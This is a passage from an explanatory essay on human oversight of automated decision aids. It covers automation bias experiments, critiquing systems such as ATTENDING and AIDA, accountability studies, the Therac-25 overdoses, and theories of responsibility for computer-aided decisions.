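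The break-even rate for wrong overrides also depends on whether the person can repair the errors they recognise. If they can do so only half the time, the rate at p = 0.9 drops from 0.067 to 0.033. Woods quotes an account of circuit designers who had this difficulty. A program would lay out most of a circuit but leave five wires unconnected, and the engineer had to rethink the whole problem without knowing why the program had placed anything where it had. If missing a case of meningitis does five times as much harm as giving an unnecessary drug, and wrong overrides lead only to unnecessary drugs, the break-even rate rises fivefold, to about 6 per cent even at p = 0.98.

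A hospital that cared only about accuracy could reasonably tell its doctors to stop overriding a very good machine. If it still required them to sign each decision, they would be accountable for results they had no influence on.

### Losing the skill to intervene

The formula also treats d as fixed, but a person's ability to catch errors may decline without practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using the control rooms of industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. This resembles Licklider's complaint about humanly extended machines, but Bainbridge was more interested in what happens to the operator over the years.

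The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the system and to take over when something goes wrong. People monitor badly when almost nothing happens, and experiments on vigilance suggested that even motivated observers could not stay attentive for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use, and it tends to be necessary in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants depended on the expertise of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack it. One of her ironies is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

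Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, checking its decisions is an impossible task for the operator. The operator cannot follow the calculations as they happen, so she can only ask whether the result looks acceptable, using the judgement that the company thought inadequate.

Bainbridge was writing about process control, and doctors who see patients all day keep more of their skill than operators who watch dials. But Woods saw the same danger in expert systems, since a person who stops working through problems may lose the expertise needed to recognise a wrong answer. Bainbridge recommended giving operators regular practice, on a simulator if necessary, and displays that showed them what the automatic system was doing.

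### What happened when people used these systems

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) tested the data-gatherer role in practice by watching technicians troubleshoot electromechanical equipment with an expert system. The system told the technicians what to inspect or measure, they reported what they found, and it chose the next step or named a fault. The technicians varied in experience, and none had used the system before.

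The less experienced technicians did worse than the others because the job required more than following instructions. The work kept departing from the course the designers had planned. Instructions left out details that the technician had to supply. Equipment was in an unusual condition or had a fault the system did not cover. Sometimes a technician misread an instruction or entered a wrong result, and the program continued from the mistaken entry, leading the diagnosis away from the fault. To recover, technicians had to understand the equipment, guess what the program was testing for and notice when its questions no longer made sense. Those who took an active part in the diagnosis did better than those who only followed the program's instructions.

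Roth and colleagues studied a single system, so their results cannot show how common such breakdowns were. They do show that the designers had relied on user knowledge that the official division of labour left out. MYCIN's developers had encountered a similar reliance on the user. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes how John McCarthy, the AI pioneer, mischievously told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it. No doctor would enter this deliberately, but the program depended on doctors to avoid such mistakes.

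In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied pairs of people using a large photocopier for the first time. She filmed them as a computerised help system displayed instructions. Working in pairs made them talk, so she could hear what they thought was happening. She then compared what they said and did with the small part that the machine could detect, such as an open cover or a pressed button.

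The help system interpreted each action it detected as a step in one of its plans. This worked when users were following that plan, but an action could also fit the plan by coincidence. Users might follow the steps for one kind of copying job when they wanted another. The machine would then display the next instruction, which they took as confirmation that they were doing the right thing. The error became apparent several steps later, when neither the users nor the machine could easily trace where it had begun. A person standing beside them would have heard them say what they wanted, or seen them hesitate.

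Suchman argued that people keep a conversation on course by continually noticing and repairing misunderstandings, using speech, gesture and their surroundings, rather than by working out each other's plans correctly in advance. The copier had almost no access to these resources. She therefore doubted that it could share an understanding of the task as a human partner does, however good its plans were. She also thought designers misled people by describing such machines as partners in conversation.

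Her evidence came from a help system with a few sensors. A machine with better sensors could avoid some of the mistakes she recorded, but it would still have to detect when it had misunderstood someone. In the meantime, her findings favoured advice that did not depend on the machine correctly inferring what the user meant to do.

### Joint cognitive systems

In 1983 Woods and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed that designers treat a person and a machine working together as one unit, a joint cognitive system. They defined a cognitive system as anything that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. A person fits this definition, as does a person working with a machine, and a sufficiently capable program might too. Unlike Engelbart, they could draw on research about operators' mistakes to say what the machine should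 contribute.

Woods wanted designers to start with the weak point in people's current performance. If the work is dangerous, automating it may be the right solution. If people forget things, a machine that does the same task in parallel may help. But operators in emergencies often settled on an explanation too early and stuck to it. A program that gives only one answer might make that worse, while one that lists other explanations for the same readings could help.

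Woods took his model of good advice from studies by James Alty and Michael Coombs of university staff who helped people with computer problems. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and delivered a solution. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a smaller problem than the one the user had. In the better sessions, both parties helped define the problem, and each had to learn something about the other's subject. Woods noticed that the bad human advisers closely resembled the standard expert system. A useful adviser, human or machine, should be able to say what would happen if the user took a certain step, what side effects it might have and what had to be in place first.

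This account of advice is persuasive, although Woods had little evidence that machines designed this way improved decisions. It has still lasted well. *A Brief History of the Relationship Between Expertise and Artificial Intelligence* (Schraagen and van Diggelen, 2021) applies the joint view to machine learning, with radiology as its example, and adds that experts need new skills to work with such systems.

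Judging the person and the machine together shows whether the combination works, but it helps less with accountability. After a failure, a forum still has to ask what each contributed and who set up the arrangement. Woods's answer was to keep the person in charge, with the machine as a member of staff. That is fair to the person only if the machine gives her enough information to manage it.

### Critics instead of oracles

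One of the designs Woods recommended was the critiquing system. Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale, described an early one, ATTENDING, in 1983. Its name is the American term for a senior hospital doctor who supervises trainees. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and her own plan for the anaesthetic. The program compared the risks of each choice with those of the alternatives and wrote a few paragraphs of comment.

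An anaesthetist might propose succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that works within about a minute, for a patient with kidney failure who needs an urgent operation soon after a meal. She wants to protect the airway before the patient inhales his stomach contents. A critique could support the need for speed but warn that the drug raises potassium in the blood, which may already be high from kidney failure. It could then discuss a different relaxant and its drawbacks. She might keep her plan after checking the potassium, or change it.

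Miller thought critiquing suited medicine because competent doctors treat the same patient in different ways. A program that prescribes has to pick one approach, and a doctor trained in another may reject it for no good reason, as half the evaluators rejected MYCIN's penicillin. A critiquing program can accept any reasonable plan and comment on its risks. Miller also stressed that the physician bears the final responsibility, so she should do her own thinking first.

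MYCIN's developers also tried this idea. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes an experimental version of ONCOCIN that let the doctor enter her own treatment plan and interrupted only if it rated her plan significantly worse than its own. This spares her unnecessary advice in routine cases. But she may come to take the program's silence as approval, even when the problem lies outside its knowledge base, which would be a form of automation bias.

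The accuracy formula also applies to a critic, with the roles exchanged. Here p is the accuracy of the doctor's own plans, d is the share of her errors that she corrects because of the critic, and f is the share of her good plans that she abandons because of it. If she is already excellent, a few misleading criticisms can outweigh the benefit of the corrections, just as a few wrong overrides can when the machine is excellent. She is better placed than MYCIN's user to judge whether an objection is sound, because she worked out the plan herself. But each critique leaves a written warning, and if she dismisses one and the patient is harmed, she will have to explain why. Lawyers at the time could only speculate about how courts would treat such programs.

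By 1990 some builders of diagnostic programs had also turned against the older model. Randolph Miller (not the Miller who designed ATTENDING) and Fred Masarie announced its end in a short article, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. In that model, a doctor who cannot solve a case hands all of it over to the program and waits passively for its diagnosis. Miller had helped develop INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosis in general internal medicine that largely worked this way.

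Miller and Masarie argued that the doctor knows far more about the patient than she could ever type in, and that a program which sidelines her wastes that knowledge. They thought she should control the consultation, using the parts of the program that help and ignoring the rest. Their own Quick Medical Reference, which drew on INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, could still produce a list of diagnoses. A doctor could also use it as an electronic textbook, or to find diseases that might account for two puzzling findings together, and then decide for herself whether any of them fitted. Miller and Masarie based their argument mainly on their experience of building such programs. Researchers did not begin testing critiquing programs in controlled experiments until the following decade.

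## The 1990s: first experiments on cooperative aids and on holding users accountable

In the 1980s, arguments about how a program should advise people rested mostly on experience and a few observations of users at work. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University began giving different people different versions of an aid to see how each version affected their decisions. They worked with airline pilots, who often have to change route mid-flight because of weather, and with hospital technologists, who identify antibodies in blood.

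### Three versions of a flight planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how a computer-generated plan affects a person's search for alternatives. The thirty pilots who took part came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used a program that showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map of the United States, and calculated fuel and arrival times for up to four routes.

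Ten pilots had a sketching version of the program. They clicked on a chain of navigation points, and the program worked out the fuel, times and altitudes for the route. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the program find the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and at the start of each case the program also displayed a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

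The program treated forecasts as certain, a known flaw that the researchers chose one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose. Thunderstorms up to 43,000 feet high lay across the route, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern detour between two severe storms. The gap stayed open in the forecast, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile and the two could have merged, so a western detour was safer.

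The table compares this case (Case 3) with an easier one (Case 1), in which a line of storms blocked a flight from Portland and the program's suggested route was reasonable. Each row covers ten pilots.

| Version | Case 1: took the program's route | Case 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | Case 3: took the poor eastern route | Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
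| Sketching only | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Route-finding on request | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The last column shows that nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group, which is evidence that the four who accepted the poor suggestion had not simply stopped thinking. Several plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and rejected the route for that reason alone. They saw no other alternative, so they went back to the program's suggestion and examined it less critically. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

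Case 1 shows more clearly how the suggestion affected the pilots' thinking. All 30 pilots went north of the storms, but six of the ten who had to sketch their own routes stayed farther away than the program's route did. They built the route one leg at a time, and at one navigation point they could see on the map that the efficient turn passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Layton and colleagues admit that they did not foresee this difference because they, too, had failed to consider the uncertainty of the forecast in that case. They object to calling the pilots' behaviour "overreliance" because a designer cannot tell from that label what to change.

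The evidence from Case 3 is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, and much weaker than the evidence for the difference in Case 1. The conclusion refers to a design's ability to induce 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan, but one pilot in ten chose the same plan with no suggestion. The paper gives no significance test for the difference. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as one pilot against four would appear in about three experiments out of ten.

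Sketching also had drawbacks. In another case four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind display. In Case 3 one sketching pilot flew round the storms to the east and burned 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They would prefer a program that displays the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them, and warns him when a route passes too close to a developing storm.

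*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a later paper on the same problem, calls the person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for whatever a program's designers failed to anticipate. The Texas case shows how this can fail. The pilot was there to apply what he knew about storms, but the suggestion made him less likely to think about it. It might also have left him little with which to defend the route afterwards beyond its fuel and arrival figures.

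### A critic for the blood bank

Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to find out which antibodies a patient carries, because donor blood with the matching antigens could cause a dangerous reaction. She mixes the patient's serum with red cells from several donors, whose antigens she knows, and looks for reactions. If the serum does not react with a cell, she can usually rule out antibodies to that cell's antigens. Identifying the antibodies is difficult because patients may have several at once, and some react weakly.

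Stephanie Guerlain and her colleagues built a critiquing system for this task, the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA). It put the technologist's usual paper worksheet on a screen, where she marked antibodies as ruled out or likely. If she ruled one out on inadequate evidence, AIDA displayed a message explaining the problem, and she could change the mark or leave it. When she gave a final answer, AIDA checked whether the answer fitted the results and whether she had skipped a standard test.

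*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who received the program's criticisms with others who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly less often (reported p < 0.000005).

*Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, the fuller account that Guerlain's group published in 1999, covers 32 technologists and separates the cases by whether AIDA's knowledge fully covered them. It did for three cases, and nobody who used AIDA misdiagnosed those, while between about a third and two-thirds of the unaided technologists misdiagnosed each one. In the remaining case, where AIDA's knowledge was incomplete, about half of the unaided technologists made a misdiagnosis, compared with about a fifth of those using AIDA. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance,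 but there is no sign that the incomplete critic made its users perform worse.

The technologists with AIDA also had a checklist of the steps it expected, so the criticisms may not deserve all the credit.

The automatic flight planner produced a complete route before the pilot had studied the weather, and if the route was bad, he had to find the flaw himself. AIDA waited until the technologist had taken a step, then flagged any problem it detected and gave a reason she could check against test results she had just read. When its knowledge was incomplete, the flight planner still displayed a route that looked reliable. AIDA could miss a mistake or flag a correct step for the same reason, but the technologist still had her own reasoning to rely on.

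This probably explains part of the difference in results, though the experiments cannot prove it. The tasks were different, and Guerlain's group compared having a critic with having no support, whereas every pilot had some version of the planner. A critic also does not search for solutions, and the pilots with 24 per cent higher fuel consumption and unseen headwinds needed that kind of help. A critic could have pointed out the headwinds once a pilot had sketched a southern route.

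### Counting automation bias

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the behaviour that Layton and colleagues were reluctant to call overreliance. They called it automation bias. To measure it, they gave people a fallible aid and instruments that were always right, and arranged for the two to disagree at known moments. They counted omission errors, in which someone misses a problem that the aid does not report, separately from commission errors, in which someone follows the aid's instruction without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

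Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their best-known experiment of this kind in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported it to the industry as a warning about cockpit design, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and which button to press.

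The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
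| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but her own average implies 59.) The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

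The second row of the table probably overstates slightly how well unaided people did. The researchers counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it, while ordinary events required the correct response. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

Overall, students did better with the aid than without it, but hardly better than someone who obeyed it blindly, who would have scored 88 out of 100. The accuracy formula for a person checking a machine explains the small difference. The students caught 47 per cent of the aid's 12 errors, which added 5.6 correct responses, but they failed to respond correctly to 5.6 per cent of the events it handled correctly, which removed about 5 and left a net gain of less than one correct response per 100 events.

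Excessive faith in the aid does not seem to explain the errors, since the students guessed that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time and the true figure was 94. But the students who agreed most strongly that it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made many more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own performance to themselves, and 39 people is a small sample for a correlation. One of the pilots in the flight-planning study praised that program by saying that using it was "like delegating responsibility". Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability may erode if a computer system weakens its user's sense of moral agency.

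Skitka also tested some standard remedies, this time with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error, and telling people that they must check did not reliably help. The pairs may have been at a disadvantage because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, although real co-pilots have other work too. The only measure that helped was training that described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

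The participants were students working for course credit on a simple and probably dull task, so the exact rates mean little for a cockpit or a hospital ward. The comparison with unaided people is more informative, but it exists only for omissions, because people without an aid cannot follow a wrong instruction from one.

### What people had to justify

Telling people to check is weaker than telling them they will have to explain themselves. In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgements often thought in more complex ways and were less prone to certain biases. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether this applied to automation.

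They again gave students the simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Students in the accountable groups learned beforehand that they would have to explain and justify their performance to the researchers afterwards. Some groups would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their responses to events, the speed of those responses, or how well they tracked the target with the joystick. A comparison group did not expect to justify anything.

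Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. The researchers attributed omission errors to a lapse in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better.

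The pattern makes sense given what each group had to defend. Students who had to defend their tracking had good reason to watch the target, which left less attention for the gauges. Those who had to defend their speed could respond fastest by obeying the aid. The students who had to defend their accuracy were the ones with a reason to check the gauges before pressing a button.

In Bovens's terms, the student was the actor and the researchers were the forum, though the only likely consequence was embarrassment. People behaved differently when they expected to be questioned. Accountability can therefore improve decisions as well as assign blame for them, provided that people have to answer for the right thing. A hospital that questions its radiologists only about turnaround times could encourage them to accept a program's readings, although this is a long extrapolation from a joystick task.

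Students could also respond to the pressure because the gauges were accurate and in plain view, whereas a doctor with no independent way to check a program's answer could not.

### Professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had already tested accountability on professionals, with a different result. Airline pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

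Experience did not protect the pilots from these errors either. In one event, a false engine-fire message appeared while the engine's other instruments read normal, and the pilots generally shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there. This is a problem for any forum that relies on the operator's account, because a pilot explaining a decision can honestly cite evidence that never existed.

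After the experiment, the researchers looked for differences among the pilots and found one. Those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary of their work with students and pilots, reports a similar association.

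The study cannot establish that accountability works only when people have internalised it. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the results, and some pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments because they are careful people. Imposed accountability may have shown no effect because airline pilots already answer to their employers and regulators, so an interview with a researcher added little. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

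### Later tests

A later experiment supports part of the result from 2000. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable, as one would expect if accountable people rely less on a poor aid. However, the study only compared students who were held accountable with students who were not. It did not vary what they had to justify, so it does not test the most useful finding of the earlier experiment.

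In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins studied a task in which the person and the machine worked more as equals. Forty people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their decision strategy shared more. This is evidence that accountability still changes behaviour in that setting, but sharing resources is different from catching a machine's mistakes. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins says it is unclear how far the earlier research on accountability applies to newer forms of automation.

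Who asks the questions may matter as well as what they ask about. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the general research in 1999 and found that accountability helped most when people knew about it before making up their minds, did not know what their audience wanted to hear, and expected that audience to care about accuracy and about how they had reached their decision. People who know the audience's opinion tend to shift towards it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise the possibility that managers who use algorithmic advice may decide less well when they anticipate what a third party would prefer. If a manager thinks her auditors trust the algorithm, following it is the easiest choice to defend, even when she has reason to think it is wrong.

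## 1985 to 2019: theories of who answers for a computer-aided decision

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. After several massive overdoses, its console showed a low dose or none at all. The operators had no gauges that were always right, like those Skitka's students could use to check a doubtful instruction. The accidents became a standard case for writers on who should be accountable for tasks that people and computers carry out together.

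### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in Canada and the United States. Each could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and the X-rays then passed through a metal cone that absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

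AECL's previous model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. In the Therac-25, AECL left most of that work to software, and its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. Nobody ever officially investigated the accidents that followed, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

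| Accident | What the console displayed | AECL's first explanation | What happened to the patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Unknown; the clinic had no printout | The fault the hospital suspected was impossible | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", after each of five attempts | A faulty switch | Died of her cancer; would have needed a new hip |
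| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury | Survived with minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and a low dose | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical fault | Died five months later |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | A software fault, once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it | Died three weeks later |
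| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose | Another software fault, after a week of checking hardware | Died in April |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" for electron and pressed return through the remaining fields. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part had already started setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and that part missed most changes made during that time. The console displayed "beam ready", and she pressed the key to start. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed.

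The console then displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and reported a dose of only 6 units, though she had requested 202. The reading was too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine classed the problem as minor and let her resume by pressing a single key, which she did, as she often had before. The patient was getting off the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day.

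This operator was a human in the loop, since the machine delivered nothing until she pressed a key. But she had been told in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Error messages were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator could have refused to press the key, but nothing on the screen gave her a reason to. The hospital's position is different because it could have repaired the intercom and the video.

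Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, found the fault after the second Tyler overdose. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and together they discovered that the error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The older Therac-20 contained the same error. The University of Chicago's machine had been blowing fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and made many typing mistakes, but the hardware stopped the beam and nobody was hurt.

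AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, was slow to take responsibility for the overdoses. After the one in Hamilton, Ontario, it changed the switch it suspected and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it had never reproduced the failure. The physicist at Yakima later said that figure was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose there in December 1985. When the staff asked AECL in January 1986, it replied that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it knew about Hamilton and a patient in Georgia had already sued.

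The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to acting as a forum in Bovens's sense. It declared the machine defective in May 1986, rejected AECL's first letter to users because it did not describe the danger, and repeatedly sent back the company's plan for repairs. In February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The courts learned less from AECL, which settled lawsuits before trial, one before lawyers could question the man who had written the software alone over several years. He had left in 1986, and none of the employees who testified could describe his training or experience. Leveson and Turner report no penalty for any operator.

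### Four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault. She described four barriers that make it hard to establish cause or fault, or that let the people at fault avoid answering for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote in 2022 with A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer, applies these barriers to machine learning.

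The barrier she called "many hands" is the difficulty Bovens described in organisations, and the way people build software makes it worse. The person closest to the harm often did not make the decision that mattered. At Tyler the operator typed the correction, a programmer had written the code that mishandled it, and AECL had chosen to leave out the interlocks. Some of the code came from earlier machines that AECL had developed with a French company. Machine learning adds more people. One group may define the problem and collect the data, another may choose and train the model, and a third may monitor it in use. Many developers start from a general-purpose model trained by a large company. If that model then harms someone in a particular use, its creators may be partly to blame for not saying what it was for.

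By "bugs", Nissenbaum meant the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard that nobody can help. AECL's first remedy at Tyler was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the switch. Leveson and Turner accept that there is always another bug, but they conclude that an engineer who builds a machine in which one error can kill has therefore made an avoidable mistake. This is a good reply for conventional software, and it also applies to machine learning, where it is more plausible to excuse errors as inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* imagines a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. As long as it performs at that level, its developers can call every missed tumour expected.

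Another barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. People tend to stop looking once they have found one explanation for an injury, so "computer error" can end an inquiry before it reaches the people who specified, tested and sold the system. The later paper adds that people can blame mathematics in the same way. When critics found racial bias in a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible. This was mathematically true, but Northpointe had still chosen which definition to satisfy.

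Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. AECL refused to give users the source code, even after they had asked for an independent evaluation. Patients sued AECL, so it did not escape liability altogether, and a licence like HeartWise's is a clearer example. In 2022 Nissenbaum and her co-authors added "the human user as scapegoat", in which a company blames the user for misusing a system whose proper use it never made clear. They cite crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

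One suggested remedy is strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must pay for it without proof of fault. This would compensate victims when so many people were involved that fault is impossible to prove, but it would not necessarily get them an explanation, which is part of what Nissenbaum wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists her among the writers who think an exclusive focus on liability misses this.

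### Does naming the user help?

Doctors had proposed a simpler answer before the Therac-25 accidents came to light. In 1985 Randolph Miller, the INTERNIST-1 developer who later rejected the "Greek Oracle" model, wrote an article on the ethics and law of medical programs with the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner and the lawyer Alan Meisel. They regarded a program as an aid and held that the physician who used it remained responsible for the patient. This suited the programs of the time, which gave advice that doctors could ignore.

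Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who studied the ethics of computer design, argued in 1992 that only people can be morally responsible, because computers have no intentions. But they thought designers could weaken a user's sense of responsibility by giving her a mechanical role, or by making the computer seem to be an agent itself. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but Friedman and Kahn worried that staff would come to act on its predictions almost automatically, even when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. They advised designers to avoid interfaces that imitate a person. On this view, a program should display an 8 per cent survival estimate and the data behind it, instead of "I recommend ending treatment".

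Their advice is sensible, but it deals with how responsible the user feels. Whether she can fairly be held accountable for the outcome also depends on what she knows and controls. Applying the physician-responsibility rule to Nissenbaum's barriers shows how much the rule can do when the user lacks that knowledge and control.

The rule is most effective against blaming the computer, because a doctor who knows in advance that she will have to answer for a prescription cannot simply say that the program chose it. It helps a little with the problem of many hands, because the patient knows whom to ask first, and a good doctor may be able to direct the questions to others. It does not identify the cause of an accident. If Texas had declared the Tyler operator responsible, that would have revealed nothing about the eight seconds in which the program failed to register her correction.

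Whether users can find a bug depends on their resources. Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the error there because he had the expertise, a Therac-25 to experiment on and an operator with a good memory. Yakima's staff also had a physicist, and they X-rayed the first patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burn pattern on her skin. They gave up after AECL assured them that an overdose was impossible. Holding them more responsible would not have given them the reports they needed from Georgia and Ontario.

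The rule probably makes ownership without liability worse. A vendor can write the physician's responsibility into a licence, keep the code secret and point to the licence when something goes wrong. Naming the user as responsible therefore weakens one barrier, somewhat weakens two others and may strengthen this one. Woods's responsibility/authority double-bind describes the user's position under such a rule.

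### Matthias's responsibility gap

The physician-responsibility rule assumes that somebody could have been in control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
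2. With an ordinary machine, the manual divides responsibility. The operator answers for it while it behaves as the manual describes, because she can predict what it will do. The manufacturer answers when it does something else. If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the maker's.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a given case, and often cannot read what it has learned.
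4. The operator cannot make up for this. The machine may have information she lacks or work too fast for her, or supervising it may cost too much.
5. For a growing class of actions, then, neither of them has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the work.

Matthias concluded that moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap. One of his examples is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. The system learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. One day an executive is stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour because of such a mistake and misses an important meeting.

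The third premise exaggerates the contrast with older software. Matthias wrote that errors in a conventional program can always be identified, isolated and fixed, and that the programmer can explain how it works. Nobody at AECL managed to do this until a hospital physicist had done most of the work, and by then one Tyler patient was paralysed and another was dying. Software that learns is harder to predict and inspect than conventional software, but the difference is one of degree.

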